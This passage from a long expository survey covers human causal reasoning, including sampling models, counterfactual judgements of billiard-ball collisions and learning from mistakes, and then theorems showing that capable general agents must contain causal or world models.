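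4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually until there are about a dozen cases.
5. Answer the question from the tally.

In the network with one cause and two effects, the case with all three present has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Removing one effect lowers the probability to 0.08, so the reasoner accepts that change one time in four. Removing the cause but keeping both effects lowers it to 0.02, so the reasoner accepts that change one time in sixteen. Because the reasoner rejects most of these changes, a short run stays near where it started.

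The resulting judgments violate independence. If people imagine four cases, counting the first, the model's expected tallies for cases with the cause present give an effect a probability of 0.90 when the other effect is also present and 0.80 when it is not. With twelve cases, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.80. With enough cases, both are 0.80, because step 3 is a standard statistical method (the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm) that eventually visits each case in proportion to its probability.

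Weak explaining away has the same source. For a graph like the alarm's, a short run contains too many cases in which both causes and the effect are present, so learning that one cause occurred lowers the probability of the other too little.

Davis and Rehder fitted the model to judgements from 690 people in 19 experimental conditions. It fitted the judgements better than exact calculation in all 19, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, the average number of cases. It also fitted better in 21 of 25 conditions in which people judged whether an object belonged to a category with causally related features. Versions that started from a random case, or could jump to any other case in a single step, fitted worse on average.

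In a more direct test, 120 students each spread 50 pennies over the eight possible combinations of three variables. When the graph had two causes and one effect, the students put too many coins on the two prototypes, as the model predicts. When the graph had one cause and two effects, exact calculation fitted better after the penalty, although the way students spread the coins still violated independence.

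A good test of such a model is whether it predicts when an error will disappear. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, taught 112 students a diamond-shaped graph in which X causes two variables and each of those affects Z. If all four links promote their effects, the usual prototypes fit all of them. If one of the two links into Z is inhibitory, X makes Z more likely by one route and less likely by the other, and no case fits all four links. The reasoner then has no natural place to start, so the error should disappear. The average violation between the two middle variables was 9.6 points out of 100 when all the links promoted their effects and 2.5 when one was inhibitory, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

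That prediction is impressive because nobody had tested the graph before and the links from X to the middle variables were the same in both conditions. But it may not rule out simpler accounts. If people merely let each variable influence its neighbours, the positive route through X and the negative route through Z could cancel out.

If the model is right, people in a hurry should imagine fewer cases and make larger errors, but Ambuehl and colleagues report that neither violations of independence nor failures of explaining away seem to depend on time pressure. Perhaps people stop after a few cases even when they have time for more. The model does explain why the same person often gives different answers to equivalent questions, since two short runs through the same graph will seldom produce the same tally. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no broadly accepted account of all the patterns.

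### Explaining a single event

A person who hears the alarm may want to know what set it off this morning, rather than how often toast sets it off. To judge whether one event caused another, people often imagine the scene without the first event and ask whether the second would still have happened. The counterfactual simulation model, which Tobias Gerstenberg, Noah Goodman and colleagues set out most fully in 2021, makes this idea quantitative for physical events.

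Participants watch short clips of two billiard balls, A and B. The balls collide, and B then either goes through a gate or misses it. Participants rate how far A caused B to go through, or prevented it from doing so. The model makes its prediction as follows:

1. Remove A from the scene.
2. Use the laws of motion to work out where B would have gone, with a little random error in its path, because people cannot foresee this exactly.
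3. Repeat many times, and count how often the outcome differs from what actually happened.

If B went through the gate in the clip but misses it in 90 of 100 simulations without A, the model gives A a score of 0.9 as the cause. If B would have been heading for the edge of the gate without A, it goes through in some simulations and misses in others, so the score is closer to 0.5.

In a preliminary study, one group judged whether ball A caused the outcome and another judged whether the outcome would have been different without A. The two sets of ratings matched very closely. But the choice of clips could have produced this match, since a collision that changes ball B's path a lot is also likely to change the outcome. So Gerstenberg and colleagues made pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way but the outcome without A would have differed between the two clips, for instance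 because an obstacle would have blocked B's original path in only one of them. People's causal judgements differed sharply within these pairs, which a theory based only on what actually happened cannot explain.

The eye-tracking evidence comes from a 2017 experiment by Gerstenberg, Matthew Peterson and colleagues. Before the collision, participants who had to judge causation often looked ahead to where B would have gone if A had not been there. Participants who only had to judge how clearly B went through or missed the gate rarely did this, so the looks were not just a habit of following moving balls. People seem to simulate the alternative spontaneously when they judge causes, since nobody had asked the first group to imagine anything.

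Removing one ball does not always show whether it was a cause. If two balls both strike B and either would have been enough to send it through the gate, B still goes through when one is removed, yet it would be odd to say that neither was a cause. The 2021 model's predictions therefore also depend on whether the ball would have been sufficient on its own, whether it affected exactly how the outcome came about, and whether it would still have produced the outcome if the other balls had been in slightly different places. In clips with several balls, this version predicted judgements better than a rule based on visible features of the clips. Philosophers and psychologists still have no agreed rule for all such cases.

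People do not have a perfect physics engine in their heads either. Some of their errors about moving objects are hard to explain if they simulate the whole scene, so they may simulate only part of it. It is also unclear what they would simulate to explain an economic event such as a recession.

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, studied events without visible motion. They started from a 2015 proposal by Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp. Pearl's method for counterfactuals keeps the hidden facts inferred from the actual case, but Lucas and Kemp proposed that people keep them only partly. Suppose that frying bacon sets off a smoke detector unless there is a strong draught, and the detector annoys the neighbours. The chance that conditions are right for the smoke to reach the detector is usually 67 percent. After seeing all three events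 happen, a reasoner should raise it to 91 percent. Under Lucas and Kemp's proposal, people imagining how things might have gone differently use a figure in between, such as 79 percent.

Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, then asked them 56 questions, some about mice in general and some about what might have been different in a particular mouse. Lucas and Kemp's model best described 40 percent of the students. A new model, which starts from the inferred hidden facts and then imagines a limited number of alternatives, best described 29 percent. Another 21 percent hardly took the actual mouse into account. The mutation sampler, changed only so that it started from the actual case, best described only 10 percent. It fits people's general predictions well, but it therefore does not easily carry over to counterfactuals. Even the two leading models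 left much unexplained, since they correlated at about 0.95 with the group's average counterfactual judgements but at 0.64 with those of individual students.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may also have less complete causal models than they think. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. Their ratings remained low after they tried to answer a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick a cylinder lock. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

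General overconfidence does not fully explain this illusion. People's ratings of their own knowledge fell much less when they had to name capital cities, and hardly at all when they had to describe a procedure or the plot of a film. The illusion was largest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. People may mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for something they already know.

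A shallow model can still be useful. Someone who knows only that the handle makes the toilet flush has a correct graph with one arrow, and can use it to choose an action. The missing variables matter when the handle stops working, because that person cannot tell whether the chain, the float or the valve has failed. They may not realise they don't know this until they take the lid off the cistern.

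### Whether machines should copy this ability

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that AI systems should build causal models that support explanation and understanding, not just recognise patterns. They wanted these systems to start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and to combine what they learn in new ways.

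Lake and colleagues gave the video game Frostbite as one example. The player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind program had trained for about 924 hours on each game, compared with two hours for the human players, and still played Frostbite badly. They also noted that a person who knows the game can immediately pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the program would have to retrain. Their comparison of training times is now out of date. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the average human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, although not on Frostbite. It planned with a learned model of the game, which is at least partly in line with what Lake and colleagues proposed.

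The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. In one reply, *Will Human-Like Machines Make Human-Like Mistakes?*, Evan Livesey, Micah Goldwater and Ben Colagiuri agreed with the central argument but warned that people's causal models are often wrong, resist correction and get applied to situations they don't fit. Livesey and Colagiuri also study the illusion of causality. All three advised anyone building machines with the same abilities to be cautious.

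Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford went further in another reply, arguing that human knowledge is too sparse and contradictory to form intuitive theories at all, and that people generalise flexibly from remembered examples. The illusion of explanatory depth fits that view well. But remembered collisions alone would not easily explain why people look along a path a ball never took.

Lake and colleagues responded that AI research should move beyond several classic debates, including the one between coherent theories and fragments. They kept causal models on their list of ingredients and agreed that the list was incomplete.

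Whether a machine would repeat these human errors depends on their source. If people violate independence because they imagine only a dozen cases, a machine with the same graph could imagine a million and avoid the mistake. More computing power would not help a machine with the wrong graph, which would only compute the wrong answer more precisely. Resistance to correction is a third kind of problem, in how the learner uses new evidence, as when the coin toss did not lower people's ratings of a useless drug.

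## How people use causal beliefs to learn from their own mistakes

When a plan fails, the planner has to work out which part to change. Psychologists and AI researchers call this credit assignment, which means identifying the earlier action or event responsible for an outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) takes its definition from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described it as "distributing credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" that went into it.

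Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, give the example of a burnt cake. Someone who asks why the cake burned changes only the oven time. A person who instead avoids whatever came before a failure might cut the sugar as well, and would need to bake many more cakes to find out that the sugar was harmless.

### Weighting an outcome by its cause

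To repeat whatever paid off, a learner needs only the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with V now standing for the estimated payoff of an option and r for the payoff received. A belief about causes adds one factor:

V ← V + α × w × (r − V)

Here α is the learning rate and w is the probability that the learner's own choice produced the outcome. Suppose V is 0.5, α is 0.4 and the choice earns no reward, so r is 0. If the learner is certain that the choice caused this outcome, w is 1 and the value falls by 0.2. If the learner thinks there is a 75% chance that something else caused it, w is 0.25 and the value falls by 0.05. A learner with the second belief is therefore more likely to repeat the choice after the same failure.

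In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019) tested whether people learn this way by asking participants to imagine mining for gold in the Wild West. On each turn, participants chose one of two mines and found either gold or rocks. One mine might yield gold 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In some territories a bandit occasionally replaced the gold with rocks, and in others a tycoon occasionally left extra gold, whichever mine the person had chosen. Participants never saw the bandit or the tycoon do this.

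Gold in the bandit's territory must have come from the mine, so w is 1. Rocks are ambiguous. Suppose the bandit strikes on 30 percent of turns, and the miner believes that the chosen mine pays off 70 percent of the time when left alone. Then

w = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.41

The numerator is the chance that the bandit stayed away and the mine failed anyway, and the denominator adds the chance that the bandit struck. For a mine that the miner believes pays 30 percent of the time, w is 0.62. A sensible miner therefore puts more of the blame on the bandit when a good mine fails. But a miner who is wrong about a mine will use the same reasoning to discount the losses that should have corrected the mistake.

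In two experiments, with 80 and 255 people, participants learned more from gold than from rocks in the bandit's territory and more from rocks than from gold in the tycoon's. A general tendency to learn more from good outcomes could not produce that reversal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, people learned less when they believed the hidden agent had intervened, but they still learned something. The effects appeared whether or not participants knew how often the agent intervened.

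Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, in *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), had 31 people play the game in a brain scanner and compared three models of their choices. Two models used the weighted rule, one with the true 30 percent rate of intervention and the other with each person's average guess of that rate. The third model had separate learning rates for gold and rocks in each territory but made no inference about individual turns. The model using personal guesses had a 0.82 probability of being the most common in the population, compared with 0.17 for the model using the true rate and 0.001 for the model with separate learning rates.

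The effect on any single choice was small, though. Among the 255 earlier participants, those who had just found rocks chose the same mine again more often if they blamed the hidden agent, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

People also didn't need causal beliefs to find the better mine. The bandit robs both mines equally, so in that territory the good mine yields a reward 49 percent of the time and the bad one 21 percent, and a learner who ignores the bandit will still learn to prefer the good one. Causal beliefs become important when circumstances change. Suppose the bandit leaves and a new mine opens, which yields a reward 60 percent of the time. A learner who ignored the bandit values the good mine at about 0.49 and moves to the new one, while a learner who used the weighted rule values it at about 0.7 and correctly stays.

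People can also hold the right causal beliefs without using them to learn. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) gave a similar game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. After each result, participants said whether they thought the hidden agent had caused it. At every age, they mostly blamed the robber for rocks and credited the millionaire for gold. Models that used such beliefs best described the choices of adolescents and adults, but a simpler model with one learning rate best described the choices of children aged 7 to 12. Perhaps the children were less sure of their answers, so they gave them little weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing this by letting children see the agent intervene.

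### Credit by cause and credit by coincidence

Adults don't rely entirely on causal beliefs either. In the first experiment by Jocham and colleagues, shapes crossed a screen one at a time, and participants could pay a small cost to select one. Any reward arrived three seconds after the choice that earned it, often after another choice. Participants knew about the delay and had practised with it. They mostly credited the right choice, but they were also more likely to repeat a choice if an unrelated reward arrived within about a second and a half of it. They also gave some credit to whichever shape they had been choosing most often.

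The second experiment gives clearer evidence that a causal belief can change what people learn. In some rounds, participants read that each result came from the choice they had just made. In others, they read that it came from the choice one or two turns earlier, or from one of the last few choices. The results always followed after a short random delay, whatever participants had read. Participants credited the choice named in the instructions, and spread the credit over several recent choices when told only that it was one of them.

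The two kinds of learning can also work together. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, participants picked a pair of objects, and a "ghost" secretly used one of them to open a pair of treasure rooms. Each object opened a different pair of rooms, so participants could work out afterwards which object the ghost had used, and they gave that object more of the credit for the treasure. Ordinary reward learning could thus build on their knowledge of which rooms each object opened.

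But people can credit an outcome to something they know is irrelevant. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between coloured options to win coins. Only the colour mattered, and each option appeared on the left or right at random. Participants passed a quiz on the rules before starting, but they were still about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again after a win than after a loss, even when both colours were new. The habit lasted through three days of practice and cost them money. The same effect also appeared when location mattered and colour did not. It was stronger in people with less working memory, which suggests that using causal knowledge to override it takes effort.

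Brain scans give some support for separate processes. Dorfman and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, matched the plain prediction error better, while activity further back and higher up better matched the error weighted by causal belief. But the two errors were highly correlated (0.81), and a direct contrast between them found no reliable difference, so the scans are weaker evidence than the participants' choices.

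### Regret and the option not taken

People can recognise a mistake more easily if they see what the other choice would have produced. In some experiments, participants choose between two gambles and then see both results, so they can update the value of the option they rejected as well as the one they took. This takes very little causal reasoning, because participants only have to assume that the other gamble would have come out the same way if they had chosen it. Outside the laboratory, people don't see the result of the option they rejected and have to work it out from a causal model, as they do when they judge where a billiard ball would have gone.

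People who see both results can also feel regret, the sense that another choice would have turned out better. Disappointment requires only a result worse than expected. In 2004, Nathalie Camille, Giorgio Coricelli and colleagues compared healthy people with a small group of patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Healthy participants felt worse about a loss when they saw that the other gamble would have won, and they began to make choices that avoided such regret. The patients reported no regret and did not learn to avoid it. In a 2005 brain-scanning study, Coricelli and colleagues found that activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the size of the regret. A similar pattern appeared just before later choices, as if participants were anticipating regret.

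Avoiding regret doesn't always mean choosing well, because a good gamble can easily lose to a bad one on a particular turn. People also tend to learn more from a rejected option when it does worse than expected, and more from the option they chose when it does better than expected. Both biases make the original choice look better than it was.

### When imagining a better outcome helps

After a failure, people often imagine how things could have gone better, which psychologists call an upward counterfactual. According to the functional theory of counterfactual thinking, which Neal Roese and Kai Epstude set out most fully in 2008, such thoughts prepare people to do better next time. For example, a student who fails an exam thinks "if only I had started revising earlier", decides to start earlier next time, and then does so. *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual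 Thinking* explains that, under this theory, the thought may help by identifying a particular action to change or by making the person more motivated and more open to alternatives. Only the first route requires the person to be right about what caused the failure.

*The Efficacy of Downward Counterfactual Thinking for Regulating Emotional Memories* describes a second function in the theory, managing feelings. Imagining a worse outcome can be comforting. At the 1992 Olympics, bronze medallists seemed happier than silver medallists. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* attributes this to bronze medallists comparing themselves with athletes who won nothing, while silver medallists thought about gold.

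Pilots' reports of near misses contain the full sequence, from the failure to a plan for avoiding it next time. One pilot wrote that understanding the controller's words would have prevented a mistaken landing attempt, and resolved to always repeat instructions back. A report like this shows that the thought about what would have prevented the mistake occurs together with the plan, but not that the pilot went on to fly more safely.

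In 1994 Roese found that people who had imagined doing better on one set of word puzzles improved more on the next than people who had imagined doing worse. In experiments on physical tasks, people who thought between attempts about how they could have done better improved more than people who thought about something unrelated. But people who thought about what they could do next time improved about as much as those who looked back. The benefit may therefore come from having a plan, and looking back may be just one way to form one.

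The review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* concludes that upward counterfactuals help when a similar situation will come up again and the person believes a different result is feasible. They don't help when the event cannot recur or when nothing could have changed it.

Thoughts about how things could have gone differently sometimes do harm. In 2008 Sean McCrea reported that people who had prepared badly for a test could excuse their performance by thinking they would have done well with more practice. This protected their self-esteem but made them less motivated to improve. According to *For Better and For Worse*, frequent gamblers use thoughts of both better and worse outcomes to justify gambling more. A gambler might think "I nearly won" and see a reason to try again, or think "I could have lost more" and see less reason to stop.

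People can draw the wrong lesson even from a true counterfactual. In the Monty Hall game, a car is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that he knows has no car behind it, and the player may switch to the last door. Switching wins two times in three. But whenever a player switches and loses, sticking would have won, so the thought "if only I had stuck" is always correct. John Petrocelli and Anna Harris reported in 2011 that such thoughts made it harder for players to learn to switch. Players are right to imagine the car in the same place when they think back on a round, but in the next round it could be behind any door.

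### Luck, blame and outcome bias

Causal beliefs improve learning only if they are reasonably accurate, and people often hold flattering beliefs about their own part in events. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, had people hit a cartoon mole that briefly appeared on a touchscreen. In some periods they scored by hitting close enough to its centre, and in others the results were random. After each hit, they judged whether the results currently depended on skill or chance. They were right 65 percent of the time on average, but they chose skill more often after a success and chance more often after a failure.

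A mistaken belief about ability explains much of this apparent excuse-making. The model that best fitted people's judgements estimated how large they thought the scoring area was, and they consistently overestimated it. Someone who believes a shot was good enough but sees it fail has reason to suspect chance. People also gave more weight to successes than to failures, but removing that difference from the model worsened its fit less than forcing it to use the true scoring area did.

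Feedback alone may not correct people who overrate their own performance. In *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, participants received one score that combined their own performance with another player's, weighted by how much control each had. If both had equal control, a score of 60 could equally mean that the participant performed at 80 and the partner at 40, or the reverse. People who overrate themselves can therefore keep doing so without contradicting the score, unless something else changes.

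People also suspect outside interference more readily when things go badly. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), participants were more likely to think that someone had influenced a gamble if they lost. Participants in the mining experiment showed the same bias in both territories, blaming the hidden agent for losses more often than they credited it for gains. Unreliable information may add to the problem. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants sensibly learned more from credible feedback, but the presence of false feedback increased their preference for learning from good news over bad.

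Another common mistake is to judge a decision by how it turned out. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon who chose to perform a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. People rated the decision higher when they read that the patient lived than when they read that the patient died, although the surgeon knew the same facts in both cases. An owner who praised Charlie's harmless price rise in April and condemned the costly one in March would make the same mistake, because Charlie had no more reason to expect success in April. The owner should ask whether Charlie could have checked the competitor's price first.

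### Correcting errors without causal reflection

People can correct many errors without asking what caused them. Brenda Milner's patient Henry Molaison, whom brain surgery had left unable to form new memories of events, learned over three days to trace a star while seeing it only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes each day but did not remember practising, so he cannot have improved by recalling earlier attempts.

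Motor learning can work against a person's causal knowledge. In a 2006 experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer, a cursor moved at 45 degrees to the direction of the participant's hand. Participants learned to cancel the 45-degree difference exactly by aiming at a neighbouring target, and at first this worked. But they gradually drifted off course because their movements kept adjusting to the gap between where they had aimed and where the cursor went, even though they knew the cause of the gap and had already compensated for it.

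The mole experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. People hit closer to the centre after a failure than after a success, even when they had just judged the results to be random. This could be sensible caution, since aiming carefully does no harm if the results really are random, but Okamoto and colleagues found no evidence that people adjusted their aim strategically.

Monkeys and humans with damage to the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex no longer attribute outcomes to the correct causes, according to *Understanding psychiatric disorder by capturing ecologically relevant features of learning and decision-making*. They still learn from rewards, but Jocham and colleagues report that they rely mainly on cruder methods, such as crediting a reward to whatever they have done most often lately. These methods work fairly well when good actions come in long runs, but badly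 when one good choice comes among many poor ones.

Explicit causal reflection is one of several ways people correct errors. Repetition is enough when feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm, as in tracing a star. A pilot after a near miss cannot safely repeat the error until a habit fades, and once the bandit has left, a miner needs to know what the mine pays by itself. In such cases, what the person should do next depends on what caused the outcome.

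Even then, the person may not need a full counterfactual. To discount a loss, the miner has to infer whether the bandit struck, which is the first of the three steps in Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals. The weighted rule does not require estimating what the other mine would have paid on that turn. The experiments on hidden agents are good evidence that adults use causal beliefs to learn from their mistakes, but they do not show that adults have to imagine having acted differently.

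## Whether a competent general agent must have learned a causal model

Adults use causal beliefs to learn from their mistakes, but an artificial agent might learn to act well in a wide range of situations without learning what causes what. Researchers have tried to settle whether this is possible by proving mathematically that any agent that performs well enough must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

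### The good regulator theorem and Brooks's objection

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. The theorem is much weaker than its title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that it makes several strong assumptions and shows only that a regulator keeping its system as predictable as possible responds to each state in a fixed way, not at random. Conant and Ashby counted this list of responses as a model, even though the responses could all be the same. If the best way to keep a certain room warm were to leave the heater always on, the heater would count as a model of the room, although nobody could use it to predict anything about the room.

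Leonard Savage's theorem about rational choice shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it held definite beliefs and maximised expected utility given them. But those beliefs may be false, so the theorem also fails to show that the agent has learned anything about its environment.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in his 1991 article "Intelligence without representation". He argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a constant loop of perceiving and acting, without any explicit representation of the world. Many later successes in AI seem to support him. "Model-free" programs learn what to do without building an explicit model of their environment, and some now handle a wide range of tasks. However, researchers have found signs that some of these programs learn implicit models anyway.

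The causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns what observations leave undetermined about interventions, does not settle the dispute either, because an agent may not need to know every effect of intervening to make good decisions. It might rely on non-causal assumptions instead, as many deep learning programs seem to. Other researchers have identified exactly which causal knowledge lets a learner apply conclusions from one environment to another, but only for learners that rely entirely on causal assumptions. Assuming that agents do so would beg the question here.

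### Agents that adapt to changed environments

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes only that the agent performs well. The agent sees some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision, and receives a payoff, or utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the difference between the average payoff of its policy and that of the best possible policy.

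Next, the environment changes. The agent learns what changed and has to choose a good policy without retraining. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on these patients, so they have to work out how the treatment affects the diseases and their symptoms.

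The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect anything else that influences its payoff. This holds for predicting or classifying things but not for steering a robot.
- No single policy is best for every possible environment.
- The agent has low regret under every "local intervention" and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, for instance by setting it to 1, adding 2 to it or flipping it.
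- The variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.

The advantage of local interventions is that an experimenter can define them without knowing the causal graph. That isn't true of an intervention that makes Y depend on X, for example, because it would create a loop if Y already caused X.

The toothpaste shop example shows how restrictive the assumption about decisions is. Charlie's problem satisfies the assumption if the competitor sets its price independently. But if the competitor copies the shop's price, Charlie's price affects the competitor's, which affects sales, so the theorems don't apply.

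Richens and Everitt prove that the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. This holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions require a precise coincidence. For example, X might affect only how widely Y varies, not its average, while the payoff depends only on the average. The agent could then ignore X without reducing its expected payoff.

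If the agent has some regret, its policies determine an approximate model. When the regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow at most in proportion to the regret. The method may miss weak causal links, but it does not add false ones.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can calculate good policies for any payoff that depends on the model's variables, including payoffs it never trained on. This could explain how training on a narrow objective sometimes produces general ability. But the proof does not guarantee that training will succeed, because the training data may fit several causal graphs, as Charlie's records did.

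### Reading the graph from an agent's bets

The proof works by finding the exact point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent wins a point for correctly betting whether Y will be 0 or 1, and that X causes Y. The environment forces Y = 0 with probability q, and otherwise sets X = 1 and lets Y follow. The agent knows q, but does not know which of the two will happen. The chance that Y is 1 is then

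P(Y = 1) = (1 − q) × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

A perfect agent bets on 1 as long as this is above one half, and on 0 when it is below. The bet therefore switches where the two sides equal one half, which gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 / (2(1 − q))

An experimenter can try many values of q and watch only the bets. If the bet switches at q = 0.375, the probability must be 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. An agent that took it to be 0.7 would switch too early, at about 0.286. At q = 0.3 it would bet on 0 and win 44 percent of the time, when betting on 1 would have won 56 percent. So an agent cannot bet correctly at every q unless its policy somehow contains the figure of 0.8. (If the probability were below one half, the experimenter would force Y = 1 instead, and the same reasoning would work.)

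The experimenter then repeats the test with X set to 0. If the bet now switches at q = 1/6, the probability is 0.6. Setting X therefore changes the chance that Y is 1, so X causes Y. If Y caused X, setting X would not affect Y, and the bet would switch at the same q in both tests. The experimenter can therefore use the bets to find the direction of the arrow between two variables that are known to be linked. If the experimenter doesn't know whether X and Y are linked, the agent's payoff must depend on X too, so that the experimenter can set Y and see whether the agent's choices change.

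The same bets can also reveal causes further back. Suppose a third variable, Z, affects Y only through X. With Z set to 1, the bet switches at q = 1/3, so Y has a 0.75 chance of being 1. That chance is 0.6 when X is 0 and 0.8 when X is 1. Since 0.75 is three quarters of the way from 0.6 to 0.8, setting Z to 1 must make X equal 1 with probability 0.75. The experimenter therefore learns how Z affects X from an agent that only bets on Y. The full proof works backwards from the payoff one variable at a time, so each step has only one unknown.

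Regret makes the switch point a less precise measure of the probability. If the agent may lose up to 0.05 points on average, the estimate for a true probability of 0.8 could fall anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. The experimenter could still tell 0.8 apart from 0.6, but not from 0.78, so the method can miss weak causal links.

To see how much this matters, Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables and an arrow between them in a random direction. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30 percent of the original difference in average payoff between the two decisions, the method found the right direction about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method therefore works with mediocre agents, at least in tiny environments. The program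 calculated the agent's choices from the true model, so the simulation does not show how an agent might learn that model.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues later proved a related theorem about agents that must achieve many different goals in a single environment with fixed rules. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Unlike in the earlier theorem, the agent's actions affect what happens next. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state.

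A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

In this setting, a world model is information that is enough to predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions. To extract it, the experimenter again offers the agent a choice. Suppose pressing a button in one room opens a door with unknown probability P. The agent must press the button ten times, returning to the room as needed. Its first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times.

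If r is 0, a good agent will usually commit to "more than r", and if r is 10, it must commit to "at most r". If it switches at r = 3, P must be between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred presses and a switch at r = 30, P must be between about 0.296 and 0.306. An agent that can choose correctly over longer sequences must therefore have more accurate information about the door.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the extracted probability is at most

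√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. A depth of 51 covers the opening move and 25 attempts, each with two sub-goals.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0 | 0.006 |

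Surprisingly, the fourth row shows that even an agent that achieves goals only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent must have fairly accurate information, if it can do that for goals of depth 5,001. In the last row, the error of 0.006 is small in absolute terms but six times the true probability, so under this guarantee an agent can still do well at goals of moderate length without knowing how often rare events happen.

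To test the method, Richens and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

| Steps of experience | Average error, goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
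| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of a limit on the failure rate. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, so it may be useful for agents the theorem does not cover. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment shows that an outsider can extract a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one, but it does not show whether a model-free agent would develop one.

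### Immediate goals and changed environments

An agent whose goals concern only the next moment does not need a world model. Suppose its goal is to turn on a light, and it can press either of two buttons. It only has to know that the left button is more likely to work. It will choose the same button whether the probabilities are 90 and 60 percent or 3 and 2 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may give no information about the size of any transition probability. World models become necessary only when the agent pursues goals that take several steps.

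Brooks's view therefore holds for simple reactions but not for long-range goals. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that a general agent must have the information in a world model. This only partly supports their conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, which they see as a reason to build agents with explicit models. A model-free training method could still produce an agent that has the information. Brooks objected to explicit representations, and the theorem does not require the information to be explicit.

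The theorem implies that producing a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, Richens and colleagues expect an agent would have to keep learning as it acts, at whatever speed the environment allows.

Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to changed environments. Suppose an agent repeatedly sees the air pressure and the needle of a barometer, but cannot move the needle. It can plan for any goal if it can predict the next pair of readings from the current pair and its own action. Because both readings arrive together, it doesn't need to know which one causes the other to change. But if someone else began turning the needle by hand, an agent that expected this to change the weather would make bad decisions.

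Richens and colleagues make the same point with two variables, X and Y, in a single state. The transition probabilities are nearly always compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. So an agent that can achieve many goals must know the effects of its own actions, which is knowledge about interventions, but may know little about how other parts of its environment affect one another.

### Random policies and hidden states

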